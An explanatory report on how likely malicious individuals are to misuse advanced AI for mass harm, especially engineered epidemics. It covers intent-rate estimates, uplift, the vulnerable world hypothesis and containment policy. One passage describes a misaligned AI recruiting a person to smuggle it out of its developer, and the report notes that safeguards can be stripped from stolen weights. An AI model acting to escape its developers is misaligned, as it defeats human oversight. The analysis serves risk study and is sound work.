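# Malicious individuals and advanced AI: how likely misuse is, and what it means for containment, access and governance

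## Three motives and three responses

Misuse of artificial intelligence is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. These systems are mostly general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Nearly everyone uses them for ordinary purposes, but the same abilities would also help a fraudster, a would-be dictator or someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Researchers disagree about how much more dangerous a capable model would make such people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

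A malicious individual is a person, or a very small group without an organisation behind it, who intends serious harm or accepts it in pursuit of a goal. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets the limit at one to five people who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, though they may share its ideology. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, fits this definition, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo does not, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. Righetti focuses on such people partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances.

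They also lack a restraint that organisations have. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population tend to avoid indiscriminate slaughter because it would alienate the communities that give them recruits, resources and legitimacy. Someone working alone doesn't depend on a community in this way.

### Whose intent

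AI can cause harm without human malice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. In a mistake, neither the user nor the system has bad intent, as when a system designs a new compound on request and the compound has destructive properties that nobody foresaw. Sorting risks this way helps in choosing safeguards, since checking customers' identities does nothing about a model with goals of its own.

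The categories can overlap. In DeepMind's example, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to smuggle it out of the company. A person can also deliberately give an AI destructive goals and release it. That is misuse whatever the AI does afterwards, because a person chose to do it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) applies a similar rule to the worst case, the death of all or almost all humans. It classifies that outcome as intentional if anyone meant to kill even some of the victims, and only then distinguishes whether the intent lay with a state, an institution, an individual or an AI.

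DeepMind's definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent, so it would exclude the head of an AI company who used its best model for private ends. Defining misuse by the deliberate act of any person includes that case.

### What each wants and what each fears

According to DeepMind, societies prevent deliberate harm by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or undesirable, as when the prospect of prison deters most people. Deterrence works only on someone with something to lose, and what a person has to lose depends a good deal on what they want.

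Suppose a programmer deep in debt uses a model to break into a hospital group's computers, locks the patient records and demands half a million dollars. She does not want anyone to die, but she knows that a delayed operation might kill someone and goes ahead anyway, which is enough to make her a malicious individual. A pandemic would be no use to her, because she needs a hospital that can pay, money that keeps its value, and a place where she can live freely and spend it. She fears arrest, so the threat of punishment deters her roughly in proportion to her chance of getting caught. AI could lower that chance by helping her evade surveillance, but it could also help the investigators, and DeepMind leaves open which side gains more.

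A dismissed army officer might plan, with two friends and many AI agents, to shut down a small country's ministries and phone networks for a day and declare himself president. He needs a country left to rule, which limits how much destruction he wants. Punishment deters him less reliably because he would control the courts if he succeeded, so anything that improves his odds also weakens the deterrent. Accomplices used to be another obstacle, since any of them might refuse or talk, but automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help.

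Wanting to rule does not guarantee restraint either. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's fictional scenarios, a besieged robotics company releases lethal pathogens as a bargaining chip while holding the only vaccine. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. Critch and Tsimerman categorize the scenario under institutions, but a few people with the same means could make the same miscalculation.

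The last of the three is a retired technician, living alone, who has concluded that human life is a mistake and spends his savings on trying to start a disease that will end it. He expects to die of it himself. His motive is nihilistic, meaning a wish to destroy for its own sake, or to end human life, with no gain expected. He doesn't need a working society, a way to escape, or people to rule. The threat of prison doesn't deter him, because prison would come only after the attack. He fears only being stopped beforehand, which the police can still do.

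It is hard to say how many real people resemble the technician, partly because writers list such mixed motives under this heading. Critch and Tsimerman imagine people who want everyone dead as justice for past genocides, as an end to suffering, as a fresh start for AI without humans, or as the ultimate expression of their own dominance. Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016), a catalogue of who might build a harmful AI on purpose, lists doomsday cults, depressed people seeking suicide by AI, and psychopaths who want their names in the history books. The last group is not strictly nihilistic, because its members need someone left to read those books.

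Official labels are an unreliable guide to motive. In 2025 the FBI introduced the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for people whose goals derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make it collapse. In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, the threat analyst Clifford (2026) objects that hardly anyone under the label fits the name. Some are neo-Nazis who want collapse because they expect a white supremacist order to follow it. Others belong to online extortion networks and want sexual gratification or standing among their peers. An article in Just Security similarly argues that the definition is too broad and yet misses much of the violence it is meant to cover. A police count of "nihilistic" offenders therefore probably overstates the number of people with a nihilistic motive.

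The distinction also matters for deterrence, because a place on the FBI's priority list can be part of the reward for someone who craves notoriety. Clifford has seen members of one extortion network brag that they now rank as a terrorist threat on a level with al-Qaeda.

### Risk as a product

Analysts who want to put a size on the danger usually break it into factors and multiply. Kempkey and colleagues use the standard form for terrorism, in which expected harm equals the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the severity of the harm when one does. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make ten attempts a year, that each has a 1% chance of success, and that a success kills 1,000:

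Multiplying 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 gives 100 deaths a year. Halving any one of the three factors reduces the total to 50.

Halving any factor halves the result, so deterring half the attackers reduces it as much as a vaccine that saves half the victims. The 100 is an average that assumes about one successful attack every ten years and no deaths in between, so we can infer less from a decade without deaths than it seems.

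In practice the factors move together, because people are more inclined to try what they think will work. Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical obstacles to a large attack remain.

The number of attempts depends on the intent rate, which is the number of people per million who make a serious attempt at a given harm in a year. This rate varies enormously with the population and the harm. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* compared terrorist attacks per million members of various religious and political groups and found rates that differed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the attacks killed nobody. Righetti assumes far lower rates for attempts to make an epidemic virus: 0.3 per million among people with doctorates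 in laboratory biology, 0.03 among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 among everybody else in the model. The last group contains 200 million people, so even its low rate gives two attempts a year. Those attempts matter little in the model because only about one in a thousand of these people could make a virus, even in a proper laboratory.

These numbers are judgements, because there are hardly any past cases to count. Righetti draws on reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events whose frequency gives a first estimate for an event with little or no record. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) then gave their own estimates.

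Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do with existing tools such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who can borrow the book from a library. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the idea exact by fixing the time *t* that someone puts into an attempt and comparing the probability of success with and without an AI assistant. If getting around the assistant's refusals takes longer than its help would save, the advantage disappears.

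Uplift can increase any of the three factors. For cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that an attack works), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims). These correspond closely to success, attempts and severity, respectively.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model or a release adds to what was already possible without it. It differs from uplift, which is how much a model helps a particular person. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Suppose a new model doubles the chance of success in the example above, from 1% to 2%. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year, so the model's marginal risk is 100 deaths a year. If a rival then publishes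 an equally capable model, it gives a novice just as much uplift compared with the internet alone, but its marginal risk is close to zero because the novice already had the help. A developer can fairly cite this in defence of a release, although many releases that each add very little risk can together add a lot.

The argument comes up most often over open-weight models, whose weights (the numerical parameters acquired in training) anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these models have large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. It also notes that nobody can recall them after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that they run where no company monitors their use.

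### Containment, restriction and governance

Containment has two meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. System containment isolates a particular AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world. The usual method is sandboxing, which the International AI Safety Report rates as an effective way to limit the harm an AI agent can do, though it also prevents the agent from performing some tasks. Technology containment keeps a dangerous capability from spreading beyond a few holders. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) hope for this second kind, in which the knowledge behind the most dangerous systems will stay as closely guarded as the knowledge behind nuclear weapons. A perfectly sandboxed model still lacks technology containment if a thief can copy its weights from the server.

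Access restriction lets people use a model only under conditions such as identity checks, vetting, refusals and monitoring. Typically the company keeps the model on its own servers and customers reach it over the internet. Access restriction requires some technology containment, because whoever holds the weights can often remove the safeguards with a little further training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore pairs safeguards on use with security against theft.

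Broad-based governance covers the measures that do not depend on controlling the model: law, policing, international agreements, and defences against the harm itself. The usual lists divide measures differently. For example, *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts licences for AI developers under governance and the screening of DNA orders under technical safeguards. This report sorts measures by what they act on, so screening belongs under governance and licences do not. A licence controls who may build or release a model. Screening stops a dangerous order whether or not the customer used an AI, and would still work if every model were free to download.

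The responses would not work equally well against the three people described above. Heavier sentences might deter the programmer but not the technician, who has to be denied the means, caught in the act or met with a defence that limits the damage. Yet denying the technician the means can help the officer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that keeping powerful AI in few hands may reduce terrorism but gives governments and corporations an opportunity to entrench themselves. Someone with the officer's ambitions would benefit from working for one of the few organisations with access.

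The right mix of responses therefore depends on how many malicious people of each kind there are and how much AI adds to their ability. If there are many and AI adds little, the response should rely mostly on policing and on defences that would be worth having anyway. If there are few and AI adds a great deal, the case for keeping the strongest models out of reach becomes much stronger. In the arithmetic above, one attempt a year with an even chance of success kills 500 people a year on average, five times as many as ten attempts with a 1% chance each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, once the means of destruction are easy enough to obtain, a handful of people would be enough to end civilisation.

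## The argument that a few destructive people are enough

Bostrom made this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), using an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could have released the same energy by running an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

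In Bostrom's version, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The government might close the physics departments, but the researchers would wonder why, and some would guess right. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possession. Bostrom counts this as the optimistic outcome. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build a bomb.

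He generalises the argument by comparing inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and can't put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

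The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch people and step in reliably enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
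- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Those few are the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom calls the danger from individuals a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of people in the apocalyptic residual "make civilizational devastation extremely likely". A world can also be vulnerable in other ways, for instance if new weapons reward whichever state strikes first.

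Under this definition, the harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If they could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, it would count, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

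The two cases also differ in how many destructive people they require. One group is enough in the disease case, but the easy-nukes scenario relies on hundreds of people each destroying a city. Even if an H-bomb were easy to make, one person would struggle to get hundreds of them into hundreds of cities without being caught.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedies he considers, intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, are so drastic that each premise needs to be checked separately. The argument requires that a sufficiently destructive and easy technology is possible, that someone with access to it wants to use it, and that this person completes every step of the attempt before anyone intervenes.

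### Whether the technology is possible

In a 2018 post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that ever smaller groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, as people in the technology industry kept warning. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the H-bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

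This is decent evidence against a steady rise. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because one discovery could suddenly end a flat trend. In the easy-nukes history, a chart of the damage done by individuals would have stayed flat until somebody set off the first bomb. Whatever the trend, Hanson also fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some equally extreme scenarios involve a government with too much power.

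The physicist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic to Bostrom but questions the same premise. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist. His later essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines such a recipe as a simple set of instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough converse to Bostrom's. It holds that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. He thinks much of the disagreement over existential risk depends on which of the two hypotheses people believe.

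Nielsen thinks the absence of ruin so far is weak evidence that ruin is hard to cause. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, but a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and the idea of the landscape burning would seem absurd to them. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight.

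The example shows that a civilisation could live with such a recipe for a long time without suspecting it, but it doesn't show that ours does. Nielsen also came to think that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on more than the laws of physics. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous to a country that built a working shield first. So a defence developed in time can keep something from ever becoming a recipe for ruin. The exceptions would be what Nielsen calls "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against regardless of what else people have invented.

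He thinks recipes for ruin will probably be found eventually if discovery continues under present institutions, and that AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner. He admits he has no detailed argument for this. He attributes the disagreement partly to training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter and many economists don't. That may well explain why people disagree, but it gives an outsider little reason to side with the physicists.

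AI could make this premise easier to satisfy without anyone discovering a new weapon. If a model can handle the difficult reasoning and correct mistakes, an ordinary person might be able to carry out a method that used to require a specialist.

### Whether anyone would use it

Émile Torres complained in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that scholars of existential risk had concentrated on weapons and said little about the people who might use them. Torres asks the reader to compare two worlds. In world A, virtually every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the planet. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B seems the better place to live if the reader considers only the weapons, but not if world A is full of peaceniks and world B is full of psychopaths.

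Most terrorists, on this view, would not want to end the world even if they could. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland and Islamic State wanted to control the Middle East, and both goals require people to survive. Torres's exceptions include fanatics who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, and ecological extremists who would sacrifice humanity for the biosphere. They also include people like school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die, and some negative utilitarians. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, and a world without people would contain no human suffering.

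But World A is safe only if every citizen is a peacenik. Suppose it has eight billion citizens and one in ten million is not a peacenik. Then 800 non-peaceniks could each destroy the world. Bostrom reasons the same way. He thinks any given person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to set off a city-destroying bomb, whether from hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or curiosity. In a large enough population, somebody will want to. Several of these people don't want civilisation to end, so the group that would destroy a city is larger than the apocalyptic residual.

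The arithmetic is short. Let N be the number of people who have the means, and p the chance that any one of them makes an attempt in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt in the year is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in ten million, or an intent rate of 0.1 per million. This figure is illustrative, though it lies within the range Righetti assumed for attempts to make an epidemic virus. If ten thousand people have the means, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1% a year. If a million do, it is about 9.5% a year, and about 63% over ten years. The annual chance is close to N × p when N × p is small, so a hundred times as many capable people means nearly a hundred times the risk.

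The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that civilisation collapses within a decade is then about 99%, even if none of the 500 means any harm.

The formula holds only if people decide independently, and they probably wouldn't. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would be in everyone's mind and more people would act on it. Copycats would cluster attempts together, so for the same average number of attempts, more years would pass without any, and the years that had them would have more on average.

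The formula also treats p as a known number. Suppose there is an even chance that p is one in ten million and an even chance that it is practically zero, because this way of killing appeals to nobody. With a hundred million capable people, the chance of an attempt within a year is then about 50%, whereas fixing p at one in ten million gives over 99.99%. Adding more people doesn't remove the doubt about whether the motive exists.

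Attempts can also fail. If one in a hundred works, the 9.5% annual chance of at least one attempt among a million people becomes about a 0.1% chance of a successful one. For weapons that destroy one city at a time, the relevant quantity is the number of attempts, not the chance of at least one. At this p, a hundred attempts a year would require a billion people with the means.

The value of p can vary from person to person, because the result depends almost entirely on the average among those who have the means. It therefore matters who has the means.

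### Ability and motive in one person

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that the ability to kill many people and the motive to do it may until now have been negatively correlated, so that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. He is building on a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave some 25 years earlier, that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put terrible weapons within reach of individuals who had no large facilities or rare materials. Amodei adds that somebody able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, whereas a "disturbed loner" may want to kill a great many people but can manage a school shooting at most.

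Amodei grants that there are exceptions. Kaczynski was a mathematician and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, worked in biodefence. Amodei thinks such people become huge stories because they are so unusual.

A sufficiently capable AI would "break the correlation" by giving the loner the virologist's level of ability. Amodei worries less about a model revealing a secret fact than about it working like technical support, with a patient expert guiding an ordinary person, perhaps over weeks or months, through a process that would otherwise go wrong.

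In the formula, AI would increase both N and the average p. Suppose, with invented figures again, that ten thousand specialists have the means and each has a one in a hundred million chance of making an attempt in a year. The chance of at least one attempt is about 0.01% a year. If a million other people, each ten times as likely to act, also gain the means, the chance rises to about 9.5%. That is nearly a thousand times as high, although the number of capable people has grown only about a hundredfold.

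Nobody has shown that the correlation is negative, and Righetti assumes that intent is thirty times as common among laboratory biologists with doctorates as in the general population. The two views are partly compatible, because Righetti's rates are for attempts, while Amodei is describing who would like to kill, and people seldom attempt what they have no idea how to do. If AI made an attack look feasible to unskilled loners who want to kill, more of them might attempt one. The argument doesn't depend on a negative correlation, because unskilled people in Righetti's model do make attempts and are nearly harmless only because they lack skill.

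Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people who want to kill might not use models for such an attack, even if the models could in principle help. A disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Even with guidance, months of careful work may take more patience than most disturbed people have.

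Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and some terrorists are patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. However rare the wish to kill as many people as possible may be, "it only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, but he expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years.

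The reply is persuasive about whether attempts will happen. The objection lowers p, the chance that any one person makes an attempt, but N, the number of people able to make one, can grow by more than p shrinks. But one person acting on a destructive motive once produces only one attempt, and whether that is enough depends on how likely it is to succeed.

### How many steps stand in the way

An attacker must complete several stages to harm anyone, and a failure at any of them ends the attempt. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of this process for biological attacks. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides the process into six steps: insight (forming the intent), idea, sequence, biosystem, testing and dispersal.

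The model also assumes that an actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve as their power increases, where power includes skill, money, equipment and all other resources. The chance is close to zero for actors with little power, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the most powerful. Power itself is assumed to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in power divides the number of actors by the same factor. A great many people have hardly any power, while a handful of actors, mostly states, have an enormous amount.

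In a simplified example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any one step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Weak actors outnumber powerful ones a thousand to one, but the powerful actors' nine-to-one advantage in ability multiplies with each step an attack requires. After three steps it is 729 to one, not quite enough to offset the difference in numbers, and after four it is 6,561 to one. A successful attack that took one or two steps therefore almost certainly came from a weak actor, and one that took six almost certainly came from a powerful one.

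Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern using the full curves. If an attack happens, the culprit is likely to be a powerful actor, but as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. This result covers who would be responsible if an attack occurred, not how likely an attack is. A government that could succeed may have good reasons never to try.

In this model, AI can matter without removing any steps. If it triples the weak actors' chance at each of the six steps, from 10% to 30%, their expected successes rise by a factor of 3^6, or 729, from 0.01 to about 7.3, which is more than the powerful actors achieve. If AI instead makes one step certain and doesn't affect the other five, the increase is only tenfold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which is about whether an AI model for biology should fall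 under the strictest European rules, applies the model this way, treating making several steps easier as equivalent to shortening the chain.

All of this assumes that the steps are roughly equal in difficulty, and they probably are not. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* rates the first three of its six steps as likely to succeed and the biosystem and testing steps as unlikely, with dispersal in between. If these rough judgements are right, AI help with ideas and information would add little, while help with the later, physical steps would be much more worrying. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor.

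Michael Montague objects to this argument in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023). He argues that for a new organism meant to cause a global catastrophe, finding out whether it would spread in the outside world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He estimates that the answer depends at least 99% on the environment, so nobody can work it out from the organism's design. Even a superintelligent AI couldn't, just as it couldn't solve Y = X + 7 without knowing X or Y. Finding out takes slow and costly testing, which is beyond a malicious person with few resources. Montague concludes that governments should focus less on controlling large numbers of people's access to biotechnology and more on detecting the few big programmes that could succeed.

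In the six-step example, a step like this limits how much AI can help the weak actors. If each has a one in a million chance of passing it, and AI makes the other five steps certain, 10,000 attempts still yield only 0.01 expected successes.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors together pose most of the danger. Their abstract gives that result only for short chains. Much of Montague's argument also depends on his difficulty ratio, which is a judgement because, as he acknowledges, there is no empirical data on what modern methods would let an attacker do. An attacker could skip the testing, but Montague answers that a truly new organism would then very probably fail to spread. At two attempts a year, the average wait for a success would be half a million years if each attempt had a one in a million chance, and fifty years if each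 had a one in a hundred chance.

The more recent *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accepts that even very large AI help with the informational stages of a biological attack may barely change the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain a bottleneck. But it adds that biological design tools, automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis may turn some physical barriers into informational ones. This would only partly undermine Montague's objection. Automation can replace skilled hands, but the obstacle he describes is a lack of data about the world outside the laboratory, which automation doesn't supply.

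His argument also covers only new organisms that spread worldwide on their own. On his account, a biological agent that doesn't spread is no different from a chemical weapon, and its reach depends on how the attacker delivers it. It could still kill many people in one place. Computer attacks face fewer physical barriers, so AI could help with more of the steps, although Amodei considers them much less likely to kill.

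## How often individuals have tried to cause mass harm

People discussing who might try to kill on a huge scale often cite three cases from before modern AI. The largest is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It was an organisation with a weapons staff, so it is weak evidence about what individuals would do. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million after inflation, more than 60 times what al-Qaeda spent on the 9/11 plot. Its members tried several times to make biological agents, including anthrax and botulinum. They probably failed to keep their equipment sterile, and their attempts to spray the agents also failed. They eventually gave up on biology and made the nerve gas sarin, which they released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

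Aum may not have wanted to end humanity, though writers on existential risk often cite it as a group that did. Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the sarin attack, concluded that they expected other people to start a nuclear apocalypse and planned to survive it, rebuild and hold power in Japan.

Ted Kaczynski was more patient than Aum but had far less money. A gifted former mathematics professor, he began posting bombs in 1978, hoping to bring down industrial society, and was still doing so in his fifties. His bombs could kill only a few people at a time. Torres notes that he wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to go extinct. Some of the experts Righetti consulted think he might have tried to make a virus if he had had access to modern biology.

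Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, researched anthrax for a living, so he already had the relevant skill. His suspected motive was to win political support for continuing his anthrax vaccine programme, a plan that depended on there still being a government able to fund him. Anthrax, unlike influenza, also does not spread from person to person.

None of these attacks came anywhere near 10,000 deaths, the number at which Righetti starts to call an outbreak an epidemic.

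### Who would want an epidemic

The people Torres thinks might destroy the world on purpose, from apocalyptic believers to school shooters, would choose different weapons. For a negative utilitarian, who wants to minimize suffering, a weapon that killed half of humanity and left the rest in misery would be counterproductive. An eco-anarchist like Kaczynski might accept a pathogen that wrecked the economy but left survivors. Torres suggests that governments could use such pairings of people and weapons to decide where to look.

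Real examples are scarce. Torres later collected 15 case studies of people with motives like these, and Righetti regards only about three as close to epidemic terrorism: Kaczynski, Aum's Seiichi Endo, and Eric Harris, one of the 1999 Columbine school killers. Righetti adds Ivins as a fourth. Harris, who wrote about his hatred of humans, is the only one of the four with a plainly nihilistic motive, and he attacked with guns and home-made explosives. Amodei would predict this pattern, in which the people with the skill are not the people who wish to kill everyone, but four cases can't establish it.

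Probably hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention or concessions, which they can get much more easily with a bomb or an assassination. An infectious disease would also reach the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Lone attackers in particular tend to choose simple plots, but even al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the 9/11 plan because of its scale and complexity.

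The opposing argument is that a few people don't fit this description. Some doomsday cults, anti-natalists (who think it wrong to bring people into existence) and ecological extremists hold beliefs that could justify killing nearly everyone. Someone acting alone may have no group to protect. The difficulty and novelty of causing an epidemic might even attract someone who wants to shock the world, and 9/11 was also unprecedented. Several experts Righetti interviewed accept that the motive is exceptionally rare but think an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation.

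Beliefs of this kind have already led to violence, but with ordinary weapons. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 was an anti-natalist. His case suggests that an ideology can give someone a motive for omnicide without changing attackers' usual preference for simple methods. It doesn't show what such a person would do if the harder method became easy.

### Four estimates of the intent rate

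To put a number on intent, Righetti counts only people who would spend at least a month of serious effort in a given year on making an epidemic virus. Many more might tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague, and some of those might press a button to start one, but few would begin the work. Four methods give very different answers:

| Method | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti reads it |
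|---|---|---|
| Past chemical and biological cases | 0.01 | Best guess, with errors in both directions |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | Best guess |
| People with relevant beliefs × share who act | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 for science and engineering graduates | Upper bound |

The first row starts from a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leaving out toxins, it lists 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which people sought biological agents, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. Righetti divides these six or seven cases among some 21 million science and engineering graduates over 30 years:

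6.5 ÷ (21 million × 30) ≈ 0.01 per million a year

This figure could be too high, because many people who want a biological agent would not want an epidemic. It could also be too low, because databases seldom include plots that ended early. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel out.

The researcher Rose Hadshar, who did some of the analysis for Righetti, asked the narrower question of which past plotters would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She counted the equivalent of two and a half cases with suitable education between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.002 per million a year. Her one strong case was Aum, and the doubtful ones included Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The figure therefore comes from organisations, although it is meant to inform an estimate about people acting alone.

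The second method uses rare crimes with better records. Commercial pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft at a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots a year. Public mass shootings in the United States occur at a rate of about 0.015 per million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than either, so these figures are used as upper bounds on its rate.

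Plots to kill a US president are meant to be a closer match, because they are also rare and specific. There have been 32 since the Second World War. The main text divides these by 400 million person-years to get about 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives 400 million as the number of person-years per plot. The appendix is right. An average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is about 0.0023 per million, and the main text's figure is some forty times too high.

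The third method starts with people's beliefs. Righetti compares the sizes of online forums and the volume of internet searches to estimate that about 450,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views whose extreme version could justify an epidemic. Perhaps 2% to 8% of them hold something like the extreme version. To estimate how many of those would act, Righetti looks at other movements. About one in 6,000 American supporters of jihadist violence joined a foreign terrorist organisation each year, while far-right extremists committed about one killing a year for every 650,000 supporters. Righetti then assumes that 10% to 50% of the resulting attackers would try to cause a pandemic.

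The median result is one attempt every ten years in the United States, or about 0.0005 per million people a year. Righetti treats the method as a lower bound because it leaves out people without an ideological motive, apparently including Ivins. The inputs are also very rough. Many people on a misanthropy forum are joking, and nobody knows whether the same share are joking on an environmental forum.

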